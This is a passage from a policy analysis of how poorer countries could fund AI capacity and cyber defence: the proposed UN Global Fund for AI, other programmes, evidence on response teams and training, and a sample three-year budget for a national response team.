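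Poorer countries also have less to trade with AI developers than with drug companies. The vaccine agreement is partly an exchange, in which countries provide samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get a share of the products in return. Countries could share malicious software and records of attacks with AI developers, who could use them to detect misuse. But developers can get much of that information elsewhere, so they would have less reason to agree to an exchange.

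Reserving a percentage also makes more sense for vaccines than for AI accounts, because a dose given to one person can't be given to another, while a developer could often admit a qualified hospital without removing a paying customer. The scarce resources are computing power and the time of people who review applications and help with the results, so reserving a fifth of those would be more useful than reserving a fifth of the accounts.

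A government can use a model against its critics, which it can't do with a vaccine. A developer should be able to refuse access to a government that would misuse the model, but the country's people would still need protection. Their part of the reserved share should then go to a regional team or a security firm that can protect their hospitals without giving the government the model.

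## Do funding and training programmes deliver?

Most remedies for the shortage of technicians and response teams in poorer countries need funding. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, with a target of $3 billion, seems to have attracted no public pledge in the ten months after Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for it. Older programmes have set up response teams and trained their staff, but there is little evidence on whether attacks did less damage as a result.

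### A minimum capacity for every country

In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", and governments asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres how to finance it. He answered in July 2025 with the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966).

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have hardly any AI expertise, weak connections and usually no national AI strategy. Those in tier 1 run pilot projects on basic computing equipment, and those in tier 4 develop the largest models. He proposes that every country have at least a "minimum irreducible" capacity, made up of skills, computing power, data, models it can adapt, a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. With these, a government could test uses of AI in public services, write informed laws and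 take part in talks on standards. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

This minimum does not include an incident response team. Guterres lists IT security among the legal and governance tasks for countries moving up to tier 3. A country could therefore reach tier 1 with a strategy, a university computing centre and AI pilots in its hospitals, but have no team to respond if an attacker locks the hospitals' records.

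The pilots themselves can add to the work of defence. Guterres gives Possible as one example of useful help. The organisation brought open-source health records and donated telehealth equipment to remote parts of Nepal. Patients may gain a great deal, but someone also has to keep the new records system patched.

Guterres estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move "a cohort of countries" from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. He does not say how many countries that is or what each would need. If the money were split equally among the 92 UN members that are least developed, landlocked developing or small island states, each would get $11 million to $33 million. The range looks more like a guess at what donors might commit than a sum of costs.

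### Raising money without a tax

Guterres suggests several ways to add to ordinary donations, all of them voluntary.

| Option | How it would work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from technology platforms | Companies donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions | $6 trillion to $30 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion |
| AI development bonds | Investors provide money now and donors repay them over many years | Firm promises from donors |
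| Debt swaps | A creditor cancels a debt and the debtor spends the same amount on AI capacity | Debt that the country would otherwise have repaid |
| Joint financing with development banks | Bank loans add to the Fund's grants | The borrower's ability to repay |

The contribution from platforms is modelled on a charge on airline tickets that has helped Unitaid, a global health agency, raise more than $2.5 billion since 2006. But governments such as France's make airlines collect that charge, and a company that can stop paying whenever it likes is a less reliable source. Even with the ticket charge, Unitaid has raised less in two decades than Guterres wants for AI.

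Bonds can't replace pledges either. The model is a scheme for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in which investors bought bonds backed by legally binding pledges from donor governments, lasting 10 to 20 years. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The bonds made money available sooner, but donors still had to pay.

Loans are poorly suited to cyber defence because a response team saves money mostly by preventing losses to other people, whereas a data centre may earn income to repay a loan. Guterres accepts that private finance is very hard to get for countries in the two lowest tiers, which leaves grants as the main source of funding for the teams that need help most.

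### From $3 billion to nothing yet

In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a fund to support skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, and none of them had promised to pay it.

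In July the Fund was still a proposal. The South Centre, a policy body of developing countries, asked governments to establish it (South Centre, 2026, *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*). Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for it (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). He complained there that hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment were going into AI while many developing countries received "just a trickle" (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*).

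On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the Fund was still a proposal by Guterres, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A government may have privately promised to contribute, but a ministry in Malawi can't budget for a private promise. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing appeal urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking.

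The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists only one milestone for the commitment to develop financing options, the submission of Guterres's report, and marks it completed. Tracking progress this way can make the commitment look like a success.

### The UN network

The UN has made more progress with a network of national centres for AI capacity-building, which needs less money because its members mostly contribute in kind. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated an institution, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The network opened in Geneva on 5 July with members from 19 countries and organisations. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) reports that representatives of 12 countries and the African Union signed the network's framework that day. The signatories included Kenya, Senegal, India and Cambodia, all lower-middle-income countries.

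China, Senegal and India jointly led the preparations, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the temporary secretariat and led the drafting of the rules. Poorer countries therefore had more influence over this network than over any of the developers' programmes. The members plan a shared curriculum, open computing and data, and academic exchanges. These could help a country test AI systems, but none is specifically about responding to attacks. The list of members also does not show how many people the network will train or who will pay for their travel.

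### Banks, China and a small trust fund

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began implementing their joint AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). They aim to "mobilise" at least $1 billion. Development banks usually include loans and private investment in such totals, so probably only part of the money will be grants. African governments hold about 60% of the votes in the bank, which gives them more control than they would have over a donor's own programme.

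Twenty-nine countries agreed on 16 July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Ten are African and 12 are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and others include Russia, Brazil and Cuba. China says the organization's purpose is international cooperation and governance, which could include safety, but signing the agreement did not in itself fund any country's defences. Before relying on it, a poorer member would want to know who funds the budget, how members vote and whether help comes tied to Chinese equipment. Membership could also cause political problems, because Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving apart.

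The World Bank's Cybersecurity Multi-Donor Trust Fund is much closer to what the district hospital needs. The bank set it up in 2021, with Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as its first donors. It pays for assessments of countries' cyber defences, technical advice, training and research. Its budget is in the millions of dollars, but its advice can shape the bank's much larger loans for digital government.

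| Programme | Money | Position in late 2026 | Who governs it | Safety or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Target of $3 billion | Proposal | Planned committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients | Mostly adoption |
| UN network of centres | Mainly contributions in kind | Opened in July | Member institutions, with UN support | Training and shared resources |
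| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Aim of $1 billion or more | Starting in five countries | African Development Bank and UNDP | Headline aim gives no separate sum for safety |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signatures, not a sum of money | Founding agreement signed | Member states | Cooperation and governance |
| World Bank cybersecurity trust fund | Millions of dollars | Running since 2021 | The bank, with advice from donors | Almost entirely security |

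The programmes with the largest targets focus least on protection, perhaps partly because of who gains from adoption. Microsoft gains customers as adoption grows, but very little from a well-run response team in Malawi. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up.

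Funding conditions also differ. Guterres wants the Fund to consider payment by results. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, uses this approach, releasing money as countries meet agreed targets. The difficulty in doing the same for cyber defence is choosing a target worth paying for.

### What earlier programmes measured

Programmes tend to count courses, strategies and new teams because these are easy to count. Guterres praises a German course for policymakers because over 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But a country normally has only one national strategy, so ten graduates from the same ministry could all count towards the 87%. Governments that sent officials on the course may also have been planning a strategy already. Even if the course did lead to these strategies,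 they don't make a hospital safer until someone acts on them.

Results are easier to measure in some other uses of AI. Karim reports that AI monitoring helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. A successful response team has no comparable figure to report, because its best results are attacks that fail or never happen.

There does not seem to be a public evaluation showing that losses from attacks fell after donors helped set up a national response team. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons between countries and from experiments on parts of the work.

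In *Cybersecurity capacity-building* (2021), Creese, Dutton and colleagues compared 73 countries and found low capacity in most of them. Countries with more capacity had better outcomes, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. This encouraging result fits the World Bank's finding that exposed industries grew faster where commitments to cybersecurity were stronger. But neither study looks at how countries got their capacity, so they can't show whether a donor's project created it or would create it elsewhere.

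*You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), an experiment by Li, Durumeric and colleagues, bears more directly on response teams. The researchers found thousands of networks with security problems, such as exposed industrial equipment. They sent some warnings straight to the contact listed for the network and others to national response teams, then tracked who fixed the problem over several weeks. Detailed warnings sent directly to the network's contact worked best, but most of the people contacted did nothing, and repeat messages didn't help.

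The result is a decade old and concerns one task, but it should worry donors because a team that only forwards emails may add little. If a hospital has no technician free to act, or its listed contact left years ago, the team has to telephone, visit or send someone to do the work.

Training has a similarly mixed record. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for a message failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained colleagues. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. These results don't apply to training specialists to investigate attacks, but a donor who reports only how many hospital staff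 took an awareness course has shown almost nothing about safety.

A country can have a cybersecurity team and strategy and still suffer a serious attack. Costa Rica set up a national response team in 2012 and adopted a national cybersecurity strategy in 2017 with help from the Organization of American States. A donor counting teams and strategies would have recorded both as successes. In 2022, ransomware disrupted the government for 56 days. The team may still have prevented other attacks or shortened this one, but a single country's experience isn't enough to tell. The United States then gave Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity, less than the estimated cost of one day of the disruption.

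There is even less evidence on what lasts after donors leave. Most countries in Western and Central Africa had no working response team in 2024, although ITU has helped governments plan such teams for years. Some teams may have lost their staff when the funding ended, and others may never have opened. Donors can also leave suddenly. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, which ended projects whose partners had expected years of support.

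Donors could learn much more from the share of known flaws still exposed to the internet than from the number of reported attacks. Reported attacks may rise when a team does well, because it finds attacks that nobody noticed before, and a grant that depended on the number falling would give the team a reason to stop looking. Shadowserver can measure exposed flaws from outside, but officials could cheat by blocking its scans, so someone should also visit a random sample of hospitals. Comparing countries that got help early with similar ones that got it later would separate the project's effect from general improvement. A second check two years after the last payment would show which improvements lasted.

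### Cash and credits

Companies can provide credits for their products within days, while a government grant may take a year. Credits also cost a developer less than their face value when it has spare computing power, so it can afford to give more in credits than in cash. Credits could help a response team that needs to examine thousands of files after an attack.

Credits for using an AI model are worth only what a team would otherwise have paid for the same use. Suppose a developer donates $300,000 of credits that expire after a year, and a team with two analysts can act on only $30,000 worth of results in that time. The donation is then worth at most $30,000 to the team, although the developer may announce it as $300,000. If a rival's cheaper model could do the same work for $10,000, the donation is worth only $10,000.

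Credits can also make recipients dependent on the company that provides them. Guterres suggests that companies might offer their services cheaply in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. The company may also gain a ministry whose staff are trained on its products, which will be expensive to replace when the credits run out. A recipient can limit this dependence by testing another model before the last month of credits. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and told the summit that this has to be "a condition of the sale". Recipients of donated credits should have the same right.

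Participants in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. A pool would let several countries run open-weight models without depending on one seller. It would still need money for electricity, spare parts and engineers after it opened.

Credits therefore suit temporary work, such as scanning old systems before a move to new ones. Salaries, backups and anything else that must continue next year need cash. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the UN scientific panel's similar conclusion that expertise and effective institutions matter as well as computing power, models and training numbers.

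### What $1 million buys

Suppose a donor gives a low-income country $1 million to run a national response team for three years. Assume the team's leader earns $40,000 a year and its four analysts earn $25,000 each. These salaries are many times the average income because banks and foreign employers want to hire the same people.

| Item | Three-year cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Five staff | $420,000 | Assumed salaries |
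| Specialist training and exercises | $120,000 | Six places on specialist courses, plus exams, travel and regional exercises |
| Computers, connection, backup power | $150,000 | Assumption |
| Model use | $61,200 | One test a month on each of 20 systems at $85 |
| Help with installing patches in clinics | $150,000 | 20 technicians for one year at an assumed $7,500 |
| Independent evaluation | $50,000 | 5% of the grant |
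| Reserve | $48,800 | The remainder |

The budget's price for model use comes from AISI's July estimate for a simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6. Its training line allows for courses by the SANS Institute, a large American provider, which list at more than $8,000 each. The budget has no line for Shadowserver's daily reports on exposed systems because national teams get them free.

Staff take 42% of the budget and model use takes 6%. If the team had to raise salaries by 30% to keep the analysts, the extra $126,000 would use up the reserve and about half of the money for helping clinics. If the model became free, the team would save enough to pay its staff for about five months.

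If the donor instead gives $500,000 in cash and $500,000 in credits, and still counts this as $1 million, the team can use only $61,200 of the credits. Everything else in the table apart from the reserve costs $890,000, so the team would be $390,000 short of cash. After paying its staff for three years, it would have $80,000 left for training, equipment, clinics and evaluation combined.

A stronger model makes the credits more useful. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so the same tests would cost about $306,000 if they took the same number of tokens. Even then, $194,000 of the credits would go unused, and the team would still lack the cash to pay technicians to fix what the model found.

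The budget also has to cover salaries in the fourth year. If the government paid none of the salaries in the first year, a third in the second and two-thirds in the third, it would contribute $140,000. That would leave enough of the grant to pay all five staff for one more year, and the finance ministry would already be budgeting for most of their salaries. A government too poor to do this would need a longer grant, and a donor should say at the start whether it will provide one.

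Giving each of the roughly 70 poorer economies a budget of this size would cost $70 million over three years. That is 2.3% of the Global Fund's target, or 7% of what OpenAI committed to Daybreak.
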